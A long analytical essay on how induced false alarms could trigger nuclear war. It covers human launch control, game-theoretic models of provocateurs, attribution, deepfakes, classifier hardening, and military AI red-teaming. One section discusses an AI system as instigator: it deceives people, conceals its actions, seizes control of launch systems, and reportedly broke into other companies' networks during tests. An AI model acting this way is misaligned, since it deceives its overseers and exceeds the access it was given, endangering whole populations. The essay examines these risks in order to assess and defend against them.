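The main sceptical argument is that an induced alarm could not lead to nuclear war because leaders will never let a machine make the decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives the fullest version. It discusses a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises, and replies that no real government would let a model make that decision.

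The article's strongest reason for expecting humans to keep control of launch decisions is political. Leaders usually trust their own judgement and are unlikely to hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine. In China, launch authority belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who has good reason to keep it. An American law for the 2025 financial year calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The article also cites a review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a secret project would probably not appear in published requests.

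Armed forces also need AI less in nuclear war than in conventional war. According to the article, most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance, whereas in the 2026 war with Iran American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks and had to find many of them while they were moving.

Schwartz and Horowitz give a reason to think leaders might delegate the decision to fire to a machine. They asked British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO with nuclear weapons. All three studies found some evidence that a threat was more credible or effective if a machine would carry it out, although the results were inconsistent. A government trying to frighten its opponents might therefore gain by giving up some control. Members of the public thought an automated threat more likely to cause accidental nuclear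 use, but the members of parliament did not.

Still, the sceptics are probably right about the launch decision. But an induced false alarm can lead to a launch without a machine making that decision, by giving a human a false reason to fire. A president with sole authority to launch is exactly the person the instigator wants to mislead. Schelling's remark that decisions cause war applies here unchanged.

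AI Frontiers largely accepts this point. The article warns that AI-generated images have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. It also argues that new gliding missiles, which escape detection for longer by manoeuvring around sensors, could cut the time for a decision from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. Leaders under such pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, advisers proposed some of the most dangerous options in the first few days, and the government had time to drop them.

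Human control can also fail to stop a strike based on wrong information when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. An American missile hit a school in Iran in late February 2026 and killed an estimated 120 children. Many people blamed AI, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and others familiar with the bombing who said people were at fault. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found two main failures: someone had missed an analyst's note saying that the building was a school, and the military's computer systems did not share information with one another.

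A human check works when the person has other evidence and enough time to look at it. The officers of 1979 had both, and Petrov had at least a good reason to doubt the satellites. Horowitz and colleagues expect that well-designed automation could give decision-makers more time in a crisis, but that a badly designed system could make early warning harder for its users to understand. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues note that companies now advertise systems that analyse battlefield data and act on it. If such a system summarises the evidence, drafts the options and shortens the discussion, the commander may formally make the decision without being able to reject what the system proposes.

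### Air and missile defence

Crews defending a ship or an air base against missiles may have only seconds to react, so they depend much more on automation than nuclear commanders do. They are also allowed to fire without asking a head of government. If an induced alarm ever causes someone to fire, it will most likely be one of these crews.

Accidents show how a false alarm could survive human checks and lead to a decision to fire. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases the system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. Johnson cites US Army investigators who found that automation bias was a factor. Humans were in the loop, but they had very little time and trusted a system that was wrong.

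In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two friendly fighters over the Red Sea within about a minute. Defense Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that one missile hit the first aircraft and another passed one or two plane lengths behind the second. The crew also considered a third fighter a possible threat but did not fire at it. A legal officer elsewhere in the carrier group was the first person outside the ship to notice that a contact the crew had treated as an incoming cruise missile was marked as friendly.

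The ship's captain was at fault as well as the equipment. The Navy's investigation, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), found that he had "low situational awareness", that his team could not help him regain it, and that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". The group had information that would have corrected the mistake, but it did not reach him in time.

An instigator who deceived such a crew would usually achieve little. Defensive missiles fired at nothing tend to fall harmlessly, as they seem to have done in Syria in 2018, and a crew that shoots down its own side's aircraft has no reason to attack anyone else. A false alarm in air defence would set two states against each other only if the crew hit something that belonged to the accused state or carried its citizens. That is most likely where aircraft of rival states fly close together, or where airliners are still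 flying during a crisis.

Iran's air defences made such a mistake on 8 January 2020, when they shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. By Iran's account, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors, and fired. Iran admitted the mistake three days later. The victims' governments demanded explanations and compensation, and none of them went to war.

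## Who would want to cause such an alarm, and could they stay hidden?

A nuclear war between two large powers would hurt almost every country, so few governments would want to start one, even in secret. More governments might gain from a crisis that stopped short of war. An instigator who wanted only a scare could still cause a war, because nobody can be sure how a frightened government will react.

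### Rivals, allies, factions and cults

A state that competes with both powers has the traditional motive, since it would become relatively stronger if they destroyed each other. It is also the instigator most likely to have radar jammers, military hackers and recordings of its own missile launches. But it might not escape the war. The first integrated American nuclear war plan, which took effect in 1961, aimed weapons at China as well as the Soviet Union. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, objected to killing millions of Chinese in a war that might not be theirs. A Chinese leader who had secretly provoked a war between the superpowers would probably have brought American bombs down on China too. Even a country that nobody attacked could lose its harvests and most of its trade.

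An ally that wants a stronger state to join its fight against a neighbour could try to make that state believe it was under attack from the neighbour. Allies often have better access to the state's warning systems than rivals do because they share intelligence and host each other's equipment. The British radar at Fylingdales, for example, provides missile warning to the United States. However, the ally would probably be close to the fighting, and if the stronger state discovered the trick, the ally could lose its protection.

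Israel tried something similar in 1954, with bombs instead of false signals. Its military intelligence recruited agents in Egypt to plant firebombs at American and British sites, hoping others would be blamed and Britain would keep its troops at the Suez Canal. Egyptian police broke up the network within weeks, after a firebomb ignited early in an agent's pocket. The scandal helped end the career of Israel's defence minister, but Israel kept its relations with the United States and Britain. A patron tricked into nearly launching nuclear weapons would presumably be less forgiving.

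A faction inside one state may want a crisis in order to wreck peace talks or weaken its own government. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) gives the example of militants backed by Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI, who attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan's president moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. Baliga and Sjöström argue that such militants inflame the conflict partly to relieve the pressure on them at home.

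Officials and contractors in a faction could have access to networks that an outsider would need years to enter. They would also live in one of the countries at war, so they have a strong reason to want a limited crisis. Investigators would look for suspects at home.

Terrorist or apocalyptic groups are the hardest to deter, because they might not mind being caught or might even want the war for its own sake. So far they also seem the least capable. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader prophesied a nuclear Armageddon, had trained scientists and plenty of money. It killed more than a dozen people by releasing nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but the gas was impure, and the cult's attempts at biological weapons failed. Deceiving two kinds of missile-warning sensor at once is probably harder than making nerve gas.

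### Why the accused state might prefer an unconvincing alarm

A state has little reason to cause a convincing false alarm that points to itself, because the warned state would fire at it. A government with no plan to attack is also safer if its rival's warning system works well.

A government that plans to attack, or wants to keep the option, might prefer its rival's officers to distrust their sensors. Repeated false alarms would make them discount the next report, and might lead the rival to abandon launch on warning, which would make its land-based missiles easier to destroy.

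For this purpose, the alarms should look like equipment faults and come in a quiet month. An instigator who wants a war instead needs a crisis and a believable attack. The timing of a suspicious alarm is therefore a weak clue to its motive, though genuine faults can happen at any time.

Wearing down trust in the warning system is risky for the accused state too. A false alarm does little to discredit the system unless it gets past the operators to senior officers, who might believe it. The accused state would also risk a real crisis beginning while its false alarms were still appearing.

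### A provocateur whom everyone can see through

Baliga and Sjöström's model shows that a third party may be able to push two wary sides into conflict without deceiving either of them. The model has two countries, A and B, each with one leader. The leaders choose at the same time between a hawkish action, such as mobilising troops, and a dovish one. Each leader knows their own cost of acting hawkishly, c, but not the other's. A leader's payoffs are as follows.

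| | Other leader is hawkish | Other leader is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is hawkish | −c | µ − c |
| Leader is dovish | −d | 0 |

Here µ is the benefit of being more aggressive than the other side, and d is the loss from being caught out by an aggressive opponent. If the other leader is hawkish with probability p, a leader who chooses the hawkish action instead of the dovish one gains

µ − c + (d − µ)p

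If d is greater than µ, this gain rises with p, so fear of the other side's aggression makes a leader more aggressive. Leaders with a cost below µ are always hawkish, and those with a cost above d never are. Leaders in between do whatever they expect the other leader to do.

The third player is an extremist with influence in country A, who knows how averse A's leader is to aggression. Before the leaders choose, the extremist sends a public message. The extremist loses nothing by sending it and offers no proof. Everyone knows that the extremist wants A's leader to be hawkish and B's leader to be dovish.

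Both leaders have reason to act on such a message, because the extremist is willing to provoke B only when A's leader is wavering, meaning peaceful by preference but likely to turn hawkish out of fear. At other times a provocation would make B more aggressive without changing what A does. B's leader therefore takes a provocation as a sign that A is about to turn hawkish, and turns hawkish too unless the drawbacks are prohibitive. A's leader expects this and does the same.

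The extremist's silence also does some harm, because B's leader can infer from it that A's leader is not one of the waverers, many of whom would have kept the peace if there had been no extremist. Baliga and Sjöström prove that both leaders, whatever their costs, would be better off without the extremist.

Suppose, for illustration, that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, µ is 20 and d is 60. The extremist then raises the chance that both leaders turn hawkish from 11 to 18 per cent. If d is only 30, as it might be for countries whose forces can survive a surprise attack, the chance rises only from 4.9 to 5.2 per cent. This fits Schelling's argument that mischief is dangerous mainly when waiting is dangerous. If d is less than µ, fear makes leaders back down, and a provocateur has no influence.

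Baliga and Sjöström also consider an extremist who does not know A's leader well. A provocation can then backfire, because B may turn hawkish while A stays peaceful. It is more likely to benefit the extremist when tension is already high, which is another reason for an instigator to wait for a crisis. In another version, leaders who fail to react to a provocation look weak and lose popularity. If that loss is large enough, the two leaders can no longer agree to ignore the provocation, even if both recognise it as an attempt to provoke them.

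Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012), a plain-language account of the research, notes that the provocateurs in its real-world examples had different goals from their governments. That description fits a faction better than a hostile outsider, who might want both sides to fight and would not mind B's aggression.

An induced false alarm depends on deception, but nothing in the model is hidden or faked. The alarm also appears on the warned state's screens, where the accused state cannot see it. In the model a private message would be useless, because the extremist influences A's leader by publicly provoking B's leader. An alarm could start the same spiral only after the warned state reacted visibly, for example by sending up its bombers. It could also work without the spiral, by convincing the warned state that missiles were coming.

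The hawkish action in the model can be anything from a tough line in negotiations to an act of war, so the 18 per cent in the example is not a probability of nuclear war. Leaders who would readily mobilise troops might still refuse to launch missiles.

### When nobody is sure who attacked

In 2010 William Lynn, the American deputy defence secretary, said that "a missile comes with a return address" but that a computer virus generally does not. In an induced false alarm, the supposed missiles appear to come from a particular country, but the person who forged the warning may be anywhere.

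*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models how such doubt affects deterrence when there is one defender and several possible attackers. An attacker with a chance to strike weighs the benefit against the risk of retaliation. The defender sees only an imperfect signal of whether an attack happened and who was responsible. It gains by retaliating against the right attacker and loses by retaliating against the wrong one.

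A defender can see an attack that did not happen, miss one that did, or blame the wrong attacker. All three mistakes occur in practice. In 1998 the Pentagon found intruders in its computers while it was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. The United States sent a strike team there, but the intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2018 the Democratic Party told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database, but its own Michigan branch had hired the hackers to simulate an attack.

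The model's main result is that one state's aggression encourages others. Suppose two states have the same number of chances to attack, each takes one in ten, and their attacks look identical. After an attack, the defender thinks each is 50 per cent likely to be guilty. If the first state starts taking three chances in ten, the second state's likelihood of guilt after an attack falls to 25 per cent. A defender willing to retaliate against the second state at 50 per cent may not be at 25 per cent, so the second state has less to fear from attacking.

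In Baliga and colleagues' model, when one attacker can imitate another, attackers are more likely to be imitated if they are more aggressive or if their attacks are easier to detect and attribute. Similarly, an instigator would presumably frame the country that the warned state already suspects.

Better attribution does not always strengthen deterrence, because a defender that seeks too much certainty may stop retaliating on good but incomplete evidence, which attackers can exploit. Reducing false alarms, however, always helps in the model. This supports the idea that an accused state could gain by causing unconvincing alarms, which would make its rival slower to believe a real attack.

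In the early 2000s, hackers stole a large amount of American military data, including helicopter specifications, in a series of intrusions known as Titan Rain. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* says the United States did not retaliate because it was unsure who was responsible. An apparent missile attack would leave much less doubt about the culprit, because the warning system would show where the missiles seemed to come from.

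The model leaves out the main motive for catalytic war, which is to make the defender retaliate against somebody else. Its attackers do not care whether that happens. Adding this motive would probably make imitation more attractive, since even an attack that stole or destroyed nothing could then be worthwhile. False alarms in the model also happen by chance, and the defender cannot wait for a second signal before deciding. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga and colleagues warn that hitting back hard at every cyberattack risks retaliation against the wrong party and could lead to a catastrophic conflict.

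### How long it took to expose the Winter Olympics attack

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a malware attack disrupted the official website and the stadium's wireless network. Baliga and colleagues write that American authorities attributed the attack to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and said it had used North Korean internet addresses to shift suspicion. North Korea was a natural suspect because it had a record of cyberattacks, including one on Sony Pictures.

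The software was also designed to mislead. Several security companies noticed similarities to earlier malware, some of it North Korean and some Chinese. One file contained technical data that programming tools normally add automatically, and this data exactly matched the data in the North Korean malware. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then found that the data did not match the program it was attached to, so somebody must have copied it from the older malware.

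The Washington Post reported on 24 February, 15 days after the attack, that American intelligence officials blamed Russia. Kaspersky published its finding about the forged data in March, about four weeks after the attack. The United States charged six GRU officers in October 2020, two years and eight months after it. These results came fairly quickly, from skilled investigators who had the attackers' software to examine and whose countries were not under attack at the time.

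Fifteen days is 720 times as long as the 30-minute flight of an intercontinental missile, so no investigation of this type could identify an instigator before a government had to decide whether to launch on warning. The time available may also be shrinking. The Irregular Warfare Center says Russian hypersonic weapons and anti-satellite weapons have left people less time to verify an alert than at any point since the Cold War.

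The warned state needs to establish only that no missiles are coming, which took NORAD eight minutes in 1979. It doesn't need to know who caused the alarm. Identifying the culprit matters more for deterrence, because an instigator who expects to be exposed later has a reason not to try.

The instigator is safest from investigators if the plan succeeds, since a nuclear war would destroy much of the evidence and many of the people who might look for it. But an attempt is much more likely to fail, and two angry nuclear powers would then have months to find out who was responsible. Each would have reason to help the other, if only to prove its own innocence. For a government that wants to survive, the risk of being identified is probably a stronger deterrent than the slow pace of attribution suggests.

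A failed attempt might instead pass for an ordinary fault. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant for more than a year, while the Iranians blamed bad parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage by their own people. European researchers eventually uncovered the worm because it had spread to computers around the world. An instigator who altered a warning system's data without leaving such traces might never face an investigation, because nobody would suspect a crime.

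### Forged videos and messages

In *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a talk for the Pugwash disarmament movement, Herbert Lin of Stanford University lists three ways an adversary could use AI: to interfere with nuclear command systems, to expose decision-makers to disinformation, or to make a country's nuclear forces less lethal or less likely to survive an attack. Disinformation probably takes the fewest resources. A forger needs no transmitter, satellite data or access to a military network, and can try again after a failure.

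*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher 2025, in *Foreign Affairs*) describes how a *deepfake*, a convincing false video, image or recording, might persuade a leader that an enemy's nuclear first strike was under way. It might also mislead an AI-supported intelligence platform into reporting that an adversary was mobilising or had attacked with a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material.

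The real cases Dumbacher cites are less alarming. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. In 2023 another fake led some people to believe that President Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to declare a full mobilisation. Both spread widely, but Ukraine went on fighting, and the Kremlin denied the mobilisation. Like the messages hackers sent through the Ukrainian and Russian alert apps in November 2026, the fakes were aimed at the public, and the government concerned could easily contradict them.

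An officer who receives a forged video of a general ordering an attack can check the sensors, which the video does not affect. If they show nothing, the leader can wait. A forged video is therefore better suited to worsening an existing crisis, or to preparing a government to believe a false alarm from its sensors.

In the earlier example, an alarm was a hundred times more likely during an attack than at other times. If a leader had estimated the chance of an attack at 1 in 200, the alarm would raise that estimate to about 33 per cent. If a forged video had already raised the estimate to 1 in 20, the same alarm would raise it to 84 per cent.

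Combining the two deceptions could also ruin the plan. If an analyst recognised the video as a fake, the government would know that somebody was trying to deceive it that day and would then suspect the alarm too.

Dumbacher's worry about intelligence platforms seems better founded than the one about a leader watching a fake video. The chatbot's false report about the Chinese ship was an accident, but a forger who got false material into its sources might have produced a similar report. The Pentagon also made such tools more widely available in December 2025, when it launched GenAI.mil, a platform of AI tools for its employees.

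### Could an AI system be the instigator?

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led it, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team did not examine whether an AI would try to do so. An AI would have to acquire the goal of causing extinction, gain control of key physical systems such as those that launch nuclear weapons, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human support. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps even unintentionally.

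The team thought nuclear weapons most likely could not cause human extinction, because some people would probably survive even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer also says that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, and that each would be extremely hard to carry out.

An AI would need less to start a catalytic war than to cause human extinction. It would not need to control any weapons, because the deceived government would fire its own. The war also would not have to threaten the species, though it could kill hundreds of millions of people. But the AI would still need a goal that the war served and the ability to deceive people without being noticed. Vermeer does not discuss faked warnings, so RAND's conclusion about extinction offers little reassurance about catalytic war.

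Some of the necessary skills already exist. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed tests in which their software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks. A military warning network should be much harder to enter, and there seems to be no public case of an AI system trying to fake an attack. Biddle thinks concern about rogue AI distracts people from the danger of ordinary military use of AI, and writes that the incident with the Chinese ship could have led to human extinction. That last claim goes well beyond both the evidence about the ship and RAND's finding about nuclear war.

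In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin make a more careful version of Biddle's argument. They argue that an AI could contribute to a war without launching a weapon, recommending a strike or intending any harm, by giving leaders false, misleading or out-of-context information faster than they can absorb it. Such an AI would not be an instigator, because it would not cause an alarm on purpose, but an instigator could exploit the confusion.

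Slovic and Lin also argue that accurate information would not be enough to protect leaders from bad decisions. They describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States could win, but that a nuclear strike on a city would end sooner, saving American troops. The strike was supported by 31.6 per cent of those told it would kill 100,000 civilians, and by 27.6 per cent of a separate group told it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin call this *psychic numbing*, meaning that beyond a certain scale people no longer feel the difference between one death toll and a larger one.

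When the participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent, mostly because the smaller strike now looked moderate. A leader who believed a false alarm might choose from a similar list, and might be less restrained by the number of deaths than one would hope. However, the participants were ordinary citizens not facing an apparent attack, so the experiment cannot show how a president would choose in the last ten minutes of a warning.

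## Which safeguards help, and what do they cost?

An induced false alarm has to get past a classifier, then the officers who check it, and finally a government deciding whether to fire. Each step has safeguards, but many of them make the system more likely to miss a real attack.

### Hardening the classifier

Training a classifier on adversarial examples is the best-tested defence. The benchmark figures given earlier overstate how much it reduces accuracy on unaltered images, because the best ordinary models often had better designs than the hardened ones. Bunzel also compared each hardened model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. In that comparison, the hardened models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Hardly any hardened model beat its ordinary counterpart, and none by more than 0.4 points.

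The pictures in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the same size and the attacks were equally strong, so the larger loss with 100 categories suggests that hardening reduces accuracy more when the task is harder. A program that only has to separate missiles from everything else might lose less.

Military radar images are closer to the problem than everyday photographs. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) hardened three networks that identify vehicles or ships in such images. The networks' accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

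| Network | Vehicles, unaltered | Vehicles, under attack | Ships, unaltered | Ships, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.6 | 75.7 | 54.5 | 42.4 |
| AlexNet | 92.3 | 75.4 | 45.0 | 39.0 |
| Two-Stream | 94.8 | 83.8 | 52.1 | 41.8 |

Wickramasinghe and colleagues had 2,747 training images of vehicles but only 500 of ships, and some types of ship were much rarer than others. Missile warning has the same shortage of examples of large attacks. The paper gives no results for the same networks without hardening, so it doesn't show how much hardening reduced their accuracy. It does show that a hardened network can run on a small computer, such as one on a satellite. They made AlexNet 18 times smaller, and its accuracy on attacked images of vehicles fell only from 75.4 to 73.1 per cent.

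*Certified robustness* goes further and proves that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer. One method limits how fast the score can change. If a change of size r moves the score by at most K × r, an input that scores s keeps its category as long as

r < |s| / K

Here the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input. The linear classifier described earlier had 1,000 weights of 0.1, so K is 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.16. An input that scored −3 is therefore safe against any change smaller than about 0.95, so all 1,000 inputs can move by almost 0.03 each. The earlier attack succeeded by moving each input by 0.05, which is outside this limit.

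K is hard to calculate tightly for a deep network, and a loose estimate gives a useless guarantee. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) designed the layers so that K stays at 1. They built networks with one to two billion adjustable numbers, whereas most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, this raised *certified accuracy*, the share of images for which the network's classification is both correct and guaranteed, by up to 8 percentage points.

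A second method classifies many copies of the input with random noise added and certifies the most common answer. It works with almost any network but needs far more computing for each input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds this up nearly tenfold. It also reports that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.3 to 76.1 per cent as the permitted total change to the input grew from 0.5 to 3, compared with a fall from 69.8 to 29.2 per cent for an earlier method.

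These guarantees cover very small changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, a total change of 3 spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image moves each number by about a quarter of a brightness step, where 255 steps span the full range. The attacks in Bunzel's comparison could move every number by 8 steps.

A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that even an adversarial example can receive a certificate, because the proof covers only the distance to the nearest input with a different answer. A program that always answered "no attack" would receive a perfect certificate for every input. Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to drop other precautions. They also note that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where to look for weak points.

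Hardening and certification protect against small, carefully designed changes to an input, but they don't help much against a decoy or spoofed signal that actually resembles a missile.

### Checking the signal against physics and other sensors

Software can reject a track whose motion is physically impossible. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes a program that reconstructs a vehicle's speed and path to detect implausible motion. A similar check on missiles could be strict because a coasting warhead follows a predictable path. At an altitude of 1,000 kilometres, it falls about 37 kilometres below a straight line in 100 seconds.

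But an attacker can also use the laws of motion to design a false track that passes the check. *Analysis and Detection of RIS-based Spoofing in Integrated Sensing and Communication (ISAC)* (2025) considers an attacker who picks a false path for a car so that each position and speed follows plausibly from the last. The check therefore works best against an instigator who cannot control the false signal precisely. A strict check would also reject the gliding, manoeuvring missiles that several countries are now deploying.

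A classifier can also be designed to pass inputs unlike its training data to an officer instead of classifying them, but a real nuclear attack would be unlike its training data too.

A second sensor is more useful if the false signal cannot affect it. For vehicles that navigate by lidar, *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) proposes comparing the movement the lidar implies with readings from motion sensors inside the vehicle, which a false laser signal cannot reach. If the two disagree, the vehicle navigates by its motion sensors alone. *Seeing is Deceiving* suggests pointing a thermal camera where a lidar reports an object, since a phantom made with mirrors gives off no heat.

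The same paper warns that a simple rule like this would discard a real obstacle that a camera misses in the dark. Missile warning has the same problem. In the earlier example with invented sensors, requiring two to agree nearly doubled missed launches.

Classifiers can provide a similar check on one another if different teams build them with different designs and training data. In the detector experiments described earlier, attacks designed on one type of detector often barely affected another. As with separate sensors, officers would need to see each classifier's individual output.

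### Raising the threshold

The easiest response to false alarms is to require a stronger signal before reporting a launch. In the earlier example, real launches scored 80 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose that a crude imitation averages 65 with the same standard deviation, and that a perfect one has the same distribution of scores as real launches.

| Threshold | Real launches missed | Crude imitations reported | Perfect imitations reported |
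|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 69% | 98% |
| 70 | 16% | 31% | 84% |
| 80 | 50% | 7% | 50% |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 70 stops more than half of the crude imitations that would have got through. It stops perfect imitations only at the same rate as it misses real launches, so the instigators it stops are the least capable ones.

Missing 16 per cent of launches matters less in a large attack. If the misses are independent, the system would still report about 84 missiles out of 100. A single missile aimed at the capital would have a 16 per cent chance of going unreported. A government could accept that risk and refuse to act on a warning of only a few missiles. An instigator would then have to fake dozens of consistent tracks, but an enemy could exploit the rule with a small first strike on the leadership.

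The threshold can differ between decisions. A low one makes sense for showing a track to an officer, who can dismiss it without harm, and a very high one for any action a government cannot reverse. Commanders will be tempted to lower both thresholds in a crisis, even though that is when an instigator is most likely to act.

### Hiding reactions and keeping records

A state can make probing less informative by hiding how it reacts. The CIA learned how well Soviet radars worked by listening to the crews' reports, so better encryption would have defeated much of that operation with little harm to air defence. Ordering crews to keep their radars off would have hidden more, but it would also have reduced their ability to detect aircraft.

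If a state varies its reactions, an adversary has to repeat its probes. In the earlier example, one wrong answer in ten raised the number of trials needed from ten to about fifty. A state could create such errors by deliberately not reacting to one contact in ten. But it would then also not react to one real intruder in ten, which is hard to justify unless crews secretly keep tracking the contact.

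An easier safeguard is to store the raw sensor data and the classifier's scores, so that analysts can later look for a series of similar tracks that shift a little each time. At 6,500 events a month, a rule that flagged 1 per cent as suspicious would give them 65 cases a month to review. Their review could expose the rehearsals before the final deception, though it would not help a president with ten minutes to decide. The analysts would also need to know about their own side's probes, which the Americans who assessed the Soviet war scare in 1984 did not know about.

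### What official testers have done

The Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, has run two programmes on attacks of this type. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), looked for defences against broad groups of attacks, because most existing defences stopped only a particular attack. According to its web page, *GARD*, the programme left other researchers a virtual test range, a toolbox of attacks and defences, a set of photographs of printed adversarial patterns, and deliberately simple defences to practise on.

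DARPA's GARD programme has ended. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. DARPA gave some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. A senior DARPA official called the defences "state-of-the-art", but there seems to be no public account of how well they protect any system in service.

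The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a *red team*, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have mostly tested such attacks in simulations or carefully controlled settings, so the risks to AI systems on a real battlefield "remain largely unknown".

SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers had focused too much on the model. An attacker can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, or the links that carry the data. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the red team will have to consider effects on several sensors at once. An instigator trying to deceive a warning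 system that uses dual phenomenology would have to do the same.

SABER's plan is for four months of preparation, nine months of exercises against driverless ground vehicles, a similar phase with drones, and a final review. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026. BidPulsar, a site that lists government contracts, shows a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin dated 1 February. If work began in February and is on schedule, SABER is now in its first round of exercises. No results are public.

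These sums are tiny by military standards, and red-teaming does not make a system miss real attacks. However, neither programme appears to cover missile warning. SABER could show whether attacks that work in the laboratory still work with dust, movement and bad light, but its results will be of little use for assessing satellites that detect rocket plumes.

### Forces that can wait

All these measures make a government less likely to believe a false alarm. Survivable weapons reduce the harm if it believes one. Schelling argued that a government that can retaliate after an attack does not need to act on the warning.

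How much a government loses by waiting depends on its arsenal. Suppose a state has 400 single-warhead missiles in silos and 800 warheads on submarines at sea. If it waits and a real attack destroys nine-tenths of the silo missiles, it still has 840 warheads left. A state with only 40 such missiles and nothing at sea would have four warheads left after losing the same share.

The United States is much closer to the first case. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Biden administration said that American forces could launch during an attack but did not rely on doing so for a credible response. Critics such as William Perry, a former defence secretary, want to give up the land-based missiles, which they see as the main source of pressure to launch quickly.

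Supporters of prompt launch reply that giving it up may weaken deterrence. An enemy who knows that the silo missiles will stay in the ground can plan to destroy them, but would gain little by attacking silos that may already be empty. Submarines could also become easier to find, and an attack might cut their links to the leadership. Some supporters add that if a government took its missiles off alert and restored the alert in a crisis, the other side might think it was preparing to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz's point that leaders gain credibility by tying their own hands also favours keeping prompt launch.

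The argument about silos is weak for a state with large forces at sea. An enemy that expects 840 warheads in retaliation is unlikely to attack just because its victim would lose another 360 by waiting. The argument is much stronger for the state that would keep only four. Such a state could buy submarines, but twelve new American ones will cost more than $100 billion. Mobile launchers are cheaper, though moving them in a crisis can look like preparation for an attack.

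A government could also keep the ability to launch on warning while privately deciding not to use it. The enemy could never be sure that the option was gone, so deterrence would lose little. But a secret decision wouldn't reassure the enemy, who would still fear a hasty launch and might act hastily too. The decision would also last only as long as the leader who made it stayed in office.

China appears to be moving toward prompt launch. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is building the satellites, radars and silos for what Chinese planners call an "early warning counterstrike". This posture would make China's silo missiles harder to destroy, but it would also give instigators another government to deceive.

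### Agreements between states

The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on accident measures comes closest to dealing directly with induced false alarms. Article 3 requires each side to report signs of interference with a warning system, whoever is responsible, so it covers interference by a third party.

The agreement does not forbid interference, and it helps only once the warned state has noticed something wrong. Each government also decides for itself whether an event is serious enough to report. Reporting it reveals that somebody has found a weakness in the warning system, which a government may not want its main rival to know.

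A second agreement, from 1973, requires the two powers to consult urgently if there seems to be a risk of nuclear conflict, including when a quarrel between other countries threatens to draw them in. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated it, thought it only "marginally useful".
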